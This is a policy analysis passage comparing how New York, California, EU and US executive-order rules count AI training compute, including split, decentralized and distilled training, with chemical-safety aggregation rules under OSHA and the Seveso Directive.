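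New York started with a different rule. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million
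- a model that a developer produced by distillation from such a model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million

JD Supra, a legal news site, summarized the original definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced the distillation clause and the cost test with California's approach. The change made the law narrower for distilled models but broader for large training runs, because a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million is no longer exempt.

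*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the amended text, which counts compute for the original training run and for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. The compute definition does not mention synthetic data, merged weights or distillation. Because it lists what the total "shall include", a regulator could argue that other compute also counts. A developer could reply that the legislature considered a distillation clause and removed it.

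New York's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of training.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Illinois may count compute differently from California and New York. New York's amendment shows that one clause can make a large difference, so a developer would need to check the Illinois definition separately.

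### Affiliated companies

California and New York place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize for the state their assessments of risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting critical safety incidents.

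Both states add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. New York defines an affiliate as a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, even through intermediaries. If a laboratory earns $50 million a year and its parent company earns $600 million, the laboratory counts as large. Moving a research team into a small subsidiary therefore doesn't avoid the heavier duties. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue isn't counted, however much it has invested.

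New York's definition of "affiliate" is clearer than OSHA's rule on "affiliated employers", which leaves the word undefined. But New York's definitions use "affiliate" only in connection with revenue, and no clause expressly adds one affiliate's compute to another's. If two sister companies each carry out part of a model's training, a regulator would have to rely on the definition of a person, which includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Sister companies that train one model under a common plan seem to fit those words well. Two independent companies might fit them if they had agreed to divide the work, but not if one only downloaded a model that the other had published.

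*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT, adds that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other companies' models. This does not settle whether a company that heavily retrains another company's model is a frontier developer.

The European threshold has no revenue test. Work that another company does on the provider's behalf counts as part of the same model, so a provider cannot lower its total by having a contractor or subsidiary do some of the training. Casper and colleagues would go further and treat all the legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer.

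### The computing cluster in Executive Order 14110

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used tests of location and connection much like OSHA's. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports on large AI models and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order initially defined a cluster as a set of machines in a single data center, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The connection could be "transitive", so machines A and C counted as connected if each had a fast link to machine B, even without a direct link between them.

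Meeting either test is enough for OSHA, but the order required both fast links and a shared data center. A company with two data centers, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, would have had no reportable cluster, even with a fast cable between them. If all the machines had been in one data center, their combined capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second would have exceeded the threshold.

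This would not have hidden a large model, because the order had a separate threshold of 10^26 operations that applied to models wherever they were trained. Running at full capacity, the two data centers together could have reached that total in under ten days. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. The current rules in the European Union, California and New York also count a model's compute wherever the machines are, but they include later training.

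### Three worked cases

The table applies the aggregation rules to three cases, assuming that one developer does all the work in each. The European column uses the Commission's counting method, although the European threshold is 10^25, not 10^26.

| Case | European Union | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A base run of 6 × 10^25, then 5 × 10^25 of later training | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
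| Four models of 4 × 10^25 each, kept separate | 4 × 10^25 each | 4 × 10^25 each |
| The same four models, with their weights merged into one | 1.6 × 10^26 | No express rule |
| A student of 2 × 10^24, distilled from a teacher of 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24, plus the compute for generating private training data | 2 × 10^24, with no clause on the teacher |

The base run alone is below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, but later training raises the total above it. If only pre-training counted, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends, the total would stay at 6 × 10^25 and the developer could keep improving the model without ever reaching the threshold. Counting later training prevents this, but the total then has to be recalculated whenever the developer improves the model.

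The answer is less certain if a second, independent company does the later training. In Europe, that company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, because it has used 83 percent of the original compute, well over the one-third threshold. In New York, the model seems to qualify as a frontier model, because the original run and the modifications add up to 1.1 × 10^26. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used" that much compute to train the model, and the second company has used only 5 × 10^25. It is unclear from the text whether the first company's compute also counts toward the second company's total.

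None of these laws adds up the compute of all the models a developer trains, whereas the Seveso Directive adds up the dangerous substances across a whole site. A company could train a hundred separate models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and stay below the American threshold, although each model would exceed the European one.

When the developer merges the weights of the four models, for example by averaging them, the Commission counts the training compute of all four. It makes no exception for weights downloaded from someone else, whereas Casper and colleagues would normally leave out open models from other developers. If the four models grew out of one shared base run, the sensible reading is that this run counts once. If the shared run used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and each model then used another 10^25 FLOP, the merged model would have a total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the shared run four times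 would give 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The California and New York laws have no clause on merging models. A regulator could argue that the merged model "was trained using" all 1.6 × 10^26 operations, because its weights came from all that training. A developer could answer that there was one original run of 4 × 10^25 operations, followed by a modification that took almost no compute. The regulator's argument fits the purpose of the threshold better, but the singular phrase "the original training run" supports the developer's.

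The developer might instead leave the four models separate and write software that sends each question to the most suitable one. Customers might not notice the difference. But because no weights would be combined, the Commission's rule on merging would not seem to apply, and each model would keep its own compute total.

The distilled student's teacher is above every threshold, but the Commission tells providers to leave the teacher's training out of the student's count. Providers do count the operations used to generate private training data with the teacher. If the teacher's answers took 10^24 operations to produce, the student's total is 3 × 10^24. If they took 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds the European threshold.

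*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, instead reads the guidelines as counting smaller variants of a large model as general-purpose models if the large model was one. The guidelines' passage on a model's life cycle gives this reading some support, because it mentions distillation and treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. However, a more specific rule in the guidelines expressly excludes the training of "parent" models from the cumulative count. The life-cycle passage might still matter when the same provider trains both teacher and student, because the provider could then have to cover the student in its risk assessment of the teacher.

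The student's own training used 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold in California and New York. A developer that made both models is already a frontier developer because of the teacher. It must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, but the student is arguably neither. An unrelated company that made only the student would not be a frontier developer.

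New York's original distillation clause might not have covered this student either. The 2 × 10^24 operations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on H100 chips running at half their top speed. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.2 million, less than half the $5 million the clause required.

The student's total can depend heavily on which weights it starts from. The Commission counts the training behind weights that a provider uses as a starting point, so if the student starts from a trimmed copy of the teacher's weights instead of a new set, its total rises to at least 2.02 × 10^26. In New York, the developer would also appear to be modifying "a preceding foundation model", which would add the teacher's original run. Two students with the same abilities could therefore have totals that differ by a factor of a hundred.

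## Does the chemical experience carry over to split training and distilled models?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between chemical aggregation rules and the way AI laws count training compute. AI researchers do borrow from other parts of chemical regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) refers to the Center for Chemical Process Safety alongside nuclear and aviation regulators, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces proposed "red lines" for AI partly to the bans on chemical weapons. The comparison below is therefore an inference from the two sets of rules, and no regulator is known to hold this view.

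Researchers have compared split training to a banking practice rather than a chemical one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads to avoid oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explicitly compares this to breaking up payments to evade money-laundering rules.

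American banking law makes it an offense to break up cash deposits to avoid a report, even if the money was earned legally. OSHA, by contrast, recommends dividing a chemical stock, because that can make the largest possible accident smaller. A developer that divides a training run can still end up with the same model, so banking law is the better guide to whether splitting should earn an exemption. Chemical law is more useful for deciding which parts to count together.

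### Rules that carry over

OSHA adds up the quantities in vessels connected by a pipe or hose. The closest equivalent in training is a set of machines that exchange updates to the same model, and that connection can be very loose. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a system where several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model on different data. A central program collects changes from the groups that are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. No group waits for the others. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones on tests with text and images.

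A regulator who looked only for fast connections could miss a training run split across distant sites. Executive Order 14110 defined a computing cluster partly by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Contributors on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over ordinary internet connections and exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes. OSHA's rule on hoses suits this case better, because it treats two tanks as one process even if workers connect them with a hose for only one afternoon a month. An AI rule modeled on this one would depend on whether the parts ever exchange updates, regardless of the link's speed. The European Commission reaches a similar result by counting all the compute that contributes to a model, wherever the machines are.

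The duty to prove separation also carries over. OSHA expects an employer who leaves a tank out of the count to show that the process never held the threshold quantity. An AI developer knows which runs started from which weights, while a cloud company sees only the work it hosts. Kryś and colleagues think a divided run would be hard to detect unless cloud companies shared information. It is easier for the developer to keep a record of each run's starting weights, data and compute, as a plant keeps its delivery receipts. But the chemical rule's weakness would carry over too, since an operator below the threshold does not have to send its reasons to anyone.

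OSHA does not let an employer separate two connected tanks by promising to keep a valve shut. Similarly, if a developer has two copies of a model that have been exchanging updates, a new policy of treating them as separate products does not undo the shared training, so each copy's total should still include the compute used in that training. A cap on the size of a planned run is more like a limit on how full a tank may be, which OSHA accepts if the employer has the records to prove it.

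A regulator could take this principle too far. A developer could try to merge almost any two of its models, or use both to train a third. If the regulator added up the compute of all models that could be combined, it would have to count nearly everything the company had ever trained. It makes more sense to add the compute of separate models only when someone actually combines them.

OSHA also counts connected equipment across affiliated employers, and the same approach would work for sister companies that train one model together. New York's law adds up affiliates' revenue but doesn't expressly add up their compute, so it could adopt a similar rule.

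Chemical law offers less help when the participants are independent, because neither the Seveso Directive nor OSHA's standard adds up the stocks of unrelated neighbors. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. Participants needed no approval to join and could leave at any time, and an automated system scored their contributions and chose which to use. For now a regulator could treat the organizers as the developer, since they chose the model's design and training data. That would be harder if the participants coordinated everything among themselves, but Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had fully achieved this.

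### Where the physical comparison fails

A plant no longer has duties under a threshold once it uses up its ammonia, but a model's training compute never falls. Finding a model's total requires its history, which may go back years and include work by another company, whereas an inspector can measure the ammonia in a tank. The chemical rule on peak quantities does not help, because a model's peak compute is always the same as its running total.

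A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in a way that a chemical one does not. Ten thousand pounds of ammonia is as dangerous now as it was when EPA set that amount as the threshold in 1994, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a model just below 10^25 operations can be more capable each year. The number of models above the threshold also grows. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10^26.

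Dividing chlorine between two distant tanks halves the largest amount that one accident can release, which is the main argument for allowing operators to split their stock. That argument does not apply to a training run divided among ten sites, because the developer combines the parts into a single model. It still applies to some extent to models that stay separate, since four models trained with 4 × 10^25 operations each are probably each less capable than one trained with 1.6 × 10^26. The Google result concerns copies that exchanged updates throughout their training, so it does not show that anyone could easily combine four such models later.

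Models can also be copied, which has no chemical equivalent. A tonne of chlorine can be in only one place, and it is gone once it has escaped. A developer can copy a model's weights at almost no cost and without more training compute, so the training compute total is the same for ten copies as for one. If the weights become public, the developer cannot take them back.

Copies of a model still need chips to run on, and Kryś and colleagues point out that running powerful models at scale takes specialized hardware that most people cannot afford. The closest equivalent to a chemical stock may therefore be the computing capacity someone has at a given moment, which Executive Order 14110 tried to capture with its test for clusters. A threshold on that capacity would measure how widely someone could use a model, but not how capable the model is.

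Distillation is closer to switching to a more potent chemical than to dividing a tank. Under the Seveso Directive, an operator that replaces 50 tonnes of methanol with 50 tonnes of chlorine has the same weight on site but goes from 0.1 to 5 times the lower-tier threshold, because the threshold for chlorine is lower. AI laws have no equivalent adjustment. They count a training operation the same whether the model is learning from a powerful teacher model or from ordinary text, even if the developer gains far more from the teacher.

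### How far training has spread

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), thresholds for training compute work only if advanced models need large clusters that governments can monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Spreading a training run over many sites threatens the first condition, and distillation threatens the second.

Large companies already train across several data centers. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the sites are not public. The companies have an ordinary reason to do this, since the largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much electricity as 80,000 households use, and that much power is hard to find in one place. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart,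 but expects developers to enlarge single sites first.

Reliability is another reason to divide a training run. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the Google team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails every 13 seconds. The system spent 40 percent of its time on useful training with all the chips in a single group, and 86 percent with 16 groups. These are modeled figures, since the team used only thousands of real chips. They suggest that a regulator should not take a divided run as a sign of evasion. Several companies may likewise share an industrial site for commercial reasons.

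Runs by independent participants over the internet are much smaller. The table uses figures from Lidin and colleagues, and its compute estimates are based on the European Commission's approximation of six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Where it was trained | Parameters and tokens | Estimated compute | MMLU score |
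|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | Internet | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Data center | 70 billion, 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B slightly outscored LLaMA-2-70B on this test with little more than half the compute, but it did worse on five of the other six. On HellaSwag, for example, which tests common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against 84.3. The models also used different data, and Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023. The comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a respectable model, but not that it can match the best current ones. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and scored no better than guessing, so compute can be a poor measure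 of capability.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Even at those rates, they would need more than five years to catch up, and the article describes this as unlikely to happen this decade.

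That forecast is less reassuring about legal thresholds, because a run can pass one without reaching the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold. If computing power grew 20-fold a year, a successor would pass that threshold in about a year and the American one in less than two. Growth may well be slower, and Covenant-72B was no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs. But the volunteers of Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, once pooled enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. European regulators may therefore have to decide who is responsible for a model trained on pooled computers well before such models rival those of the largest companies.

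Spreading a training run across separate groups of machines also makes it less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight with an earlier version of Google's method had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. A developer would then need 1.5 × 10^26 operations across eight groups to match a run of 10^26 in one. A compute threshold is therefore stricter for widely spread training, as long as the regulator can find all the parts.

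### What distillation passes on

For distilled models, the error is in the opposite direction, because the student's own compute understates what its developer gained. The size of the error is unclear. Laboratories and governments have published more about how much material distillers took than about how much their models improved.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The company says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

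In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. Their joint advisory names six Chinese companies and says that they extracted billions of tokens from American models. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also consider DeepSeek's publicized training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports limits on chip exports to China. Still, it gives specific evidence, such as requests it matched to individual researchers, and other reporting is consistent with its account. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese developers use American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown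 Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). The motive in these accounts is to save money and make up for scarce chips, not to stay below a legal threshold. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

The European rule on private training data would add very little to a student's total in cases like these. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 16 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens, and that the teacher had a trillion parameters and used two operations per parameter per token. Producing all the data would then have taken about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1 percent of the European threshold. The answers are valuable because of the teacher's earlier training, which the Commission leaves out.

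Measurements of the gain from distillation are older and come from much smaller models. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results in which the best distilled models matched others with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. They also list students several times smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. Size ratios are weaker evidence because they don't show how much ability the student lost. No comparable measurement seems to be public for the models of 2026, so nobody can say with confidence how much less compute than its teacher a student can use and still be dangerous.

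Anthropic expects models built by unauthorized distillation to lack their teachers' safeguards, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. A student model could therefore be easier to misuse than its teacher even if it is less capable.

### Counting related runs

The most direct remedy for split training is to add up all the runs that contribute to a model, including later training by other companies. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, whether in one step or several. Smaller amounts would not count, which would exempt the many people who lightly adapt a published model. They base the 15 percent figure on research into how a model's error falls as compute grows. A 2 percent reduction in error, the smallest they consider statistically reliable, takes about 14.4 percent more compute.

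This rule would close the gap in the European guidelines when an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24. The addition is 31 percent of the original compute, which is just under the Commission's limit but well above the rule's 15 percent, so the full 1.05 × 10^25 would count. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the proposal for Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. Their rule could also miss important fine-tuning, because one method they cite greatly improved a model's results with 1 percent of the original compute or less.

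The best objection is that regulators may be unable to find the runs they are supposed to add up. An OSHA inspector can follow a pipe, but training updates exchanged every 38 minutes may look like ordinary internet traffic. *The Closing Window* discusses limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and getting help from internet providers, but concedes that capable adversaries might get around traffic monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports the furthest version of the objection, from the academic Milton Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general.

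That objection is strong for secret projects but weaker for companies that sell their models openly. Those companies need customers, employees and many chips, and a regulator can require them to keep records. Chemical regulators likewise depend on operators to report their stocks honestly, and they inspect some of those operators.

### Counting the teacher's compute

A regulator could also add some or all of the teacher's compute to the student's. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend accounting for a compute saving of up to about 10 times when a developer reuses a model. This resembles the dioxin entry in the Seveso Directive, which multiplies the weight of each compound by a factor for its toxicity. The table applies three ways of counting to a student trained with 2 × 10^24 operations whose teacher used 2 × 10^26.

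| What counts | Student's total | Above the European threshold? | Above the American state threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| The student's own training, multiplied by 10 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The student's training plus the teacher's | 2.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Adding all of the teacher's compute is simple but covers far too much. A tiny model that sorts emails would exceed every threshold if its developer had trained it on a few thousand answers from a frontier model. Multiplying by a factor is more proportionate, but the factors for dioxins are based on measured toxicity, while the factor of 10 is a rough upper limit from old experiments. It is four times the saving they found for models of equal performance.

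Either method also requires the developer to know which model was the teacher. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct extraction may be fairly simple to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations with a model are much harder to trace. A buyer might not know which model generated the text, and the teacher's owner may keep the model's compute secret. This uncertainty is the strongest reason not to count the teacher's compute toward the threshold. The rules could still require developers to disclose any distillation they know about, which would help a regulator decide where to look more closely.

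### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests avoid both counting problems, because the result does not depend on how the developer produced the model. A distilled student that could help someone make a biological weapon would fail the same test as its teacher. The Seveso Directive already works partly this way, because it assigns a substance to a hazard category by its properties, however the substance was made, and only then applies a quantity threshold.

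The main difficulty is deciding who writes the test and who checks the result. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI companies have set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities with little explanation, and they often use internal tests that outsiders cannot easily verify. Anyone can weigh a cylinder of chlorine and get the same result, but two laboratories may disagree about whether a model gives dangerous help. Developers also have to train a model before they can test it, which is one reason *Training Compute Thresholds* argues for using compute instead.

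Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using a compute threshold to decide which models must be tested for dangerous capabilities. This is a sensible use of a rough measure, since a harmless model above the threshold would face only a test, not the full set of duties. But a capable student model below the threshold would go untested unless known distillation from a frontier model also triggered the test.

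### Regulating the developer

A law could instead base a company's duties on its overall size or AI spending, and apply them to all its riskier work. Splitting a training run between models would then gain the company nothing, much as an operator gains little by moving chlorine around a single Seveso site. California and New York partly do this with their revenue test, but the test applies only to companies that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

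Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives some indirect support to this approach. According to the article, the real purpose of the threshold in Executive Order 14110 was to make OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talk to the government about their plans, and it was adequate for that. The article predicts that compute thresholds will be ineffective for lasting rules that impose costs. If the aim is to reach a few known companies, a law could identify them directly instead of using a threshold that each of them can find technical ways to avoid.

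Such a law could miss the cases that make splitting and distillation worrying. A small company that distills a frontier model may have little revenue and few chips, and a project like Covenant-72B has no large company behind it. Duties on the original developer also wouldn't bind someone who has copied its weights. American chemical law covers small operators through the general duty clause. An AI law could similarly require anyone who releases a model to take reasonable care over hazards they know about. Like the chemical clause, this requirement would be harder to enforce than a list of specific duties.
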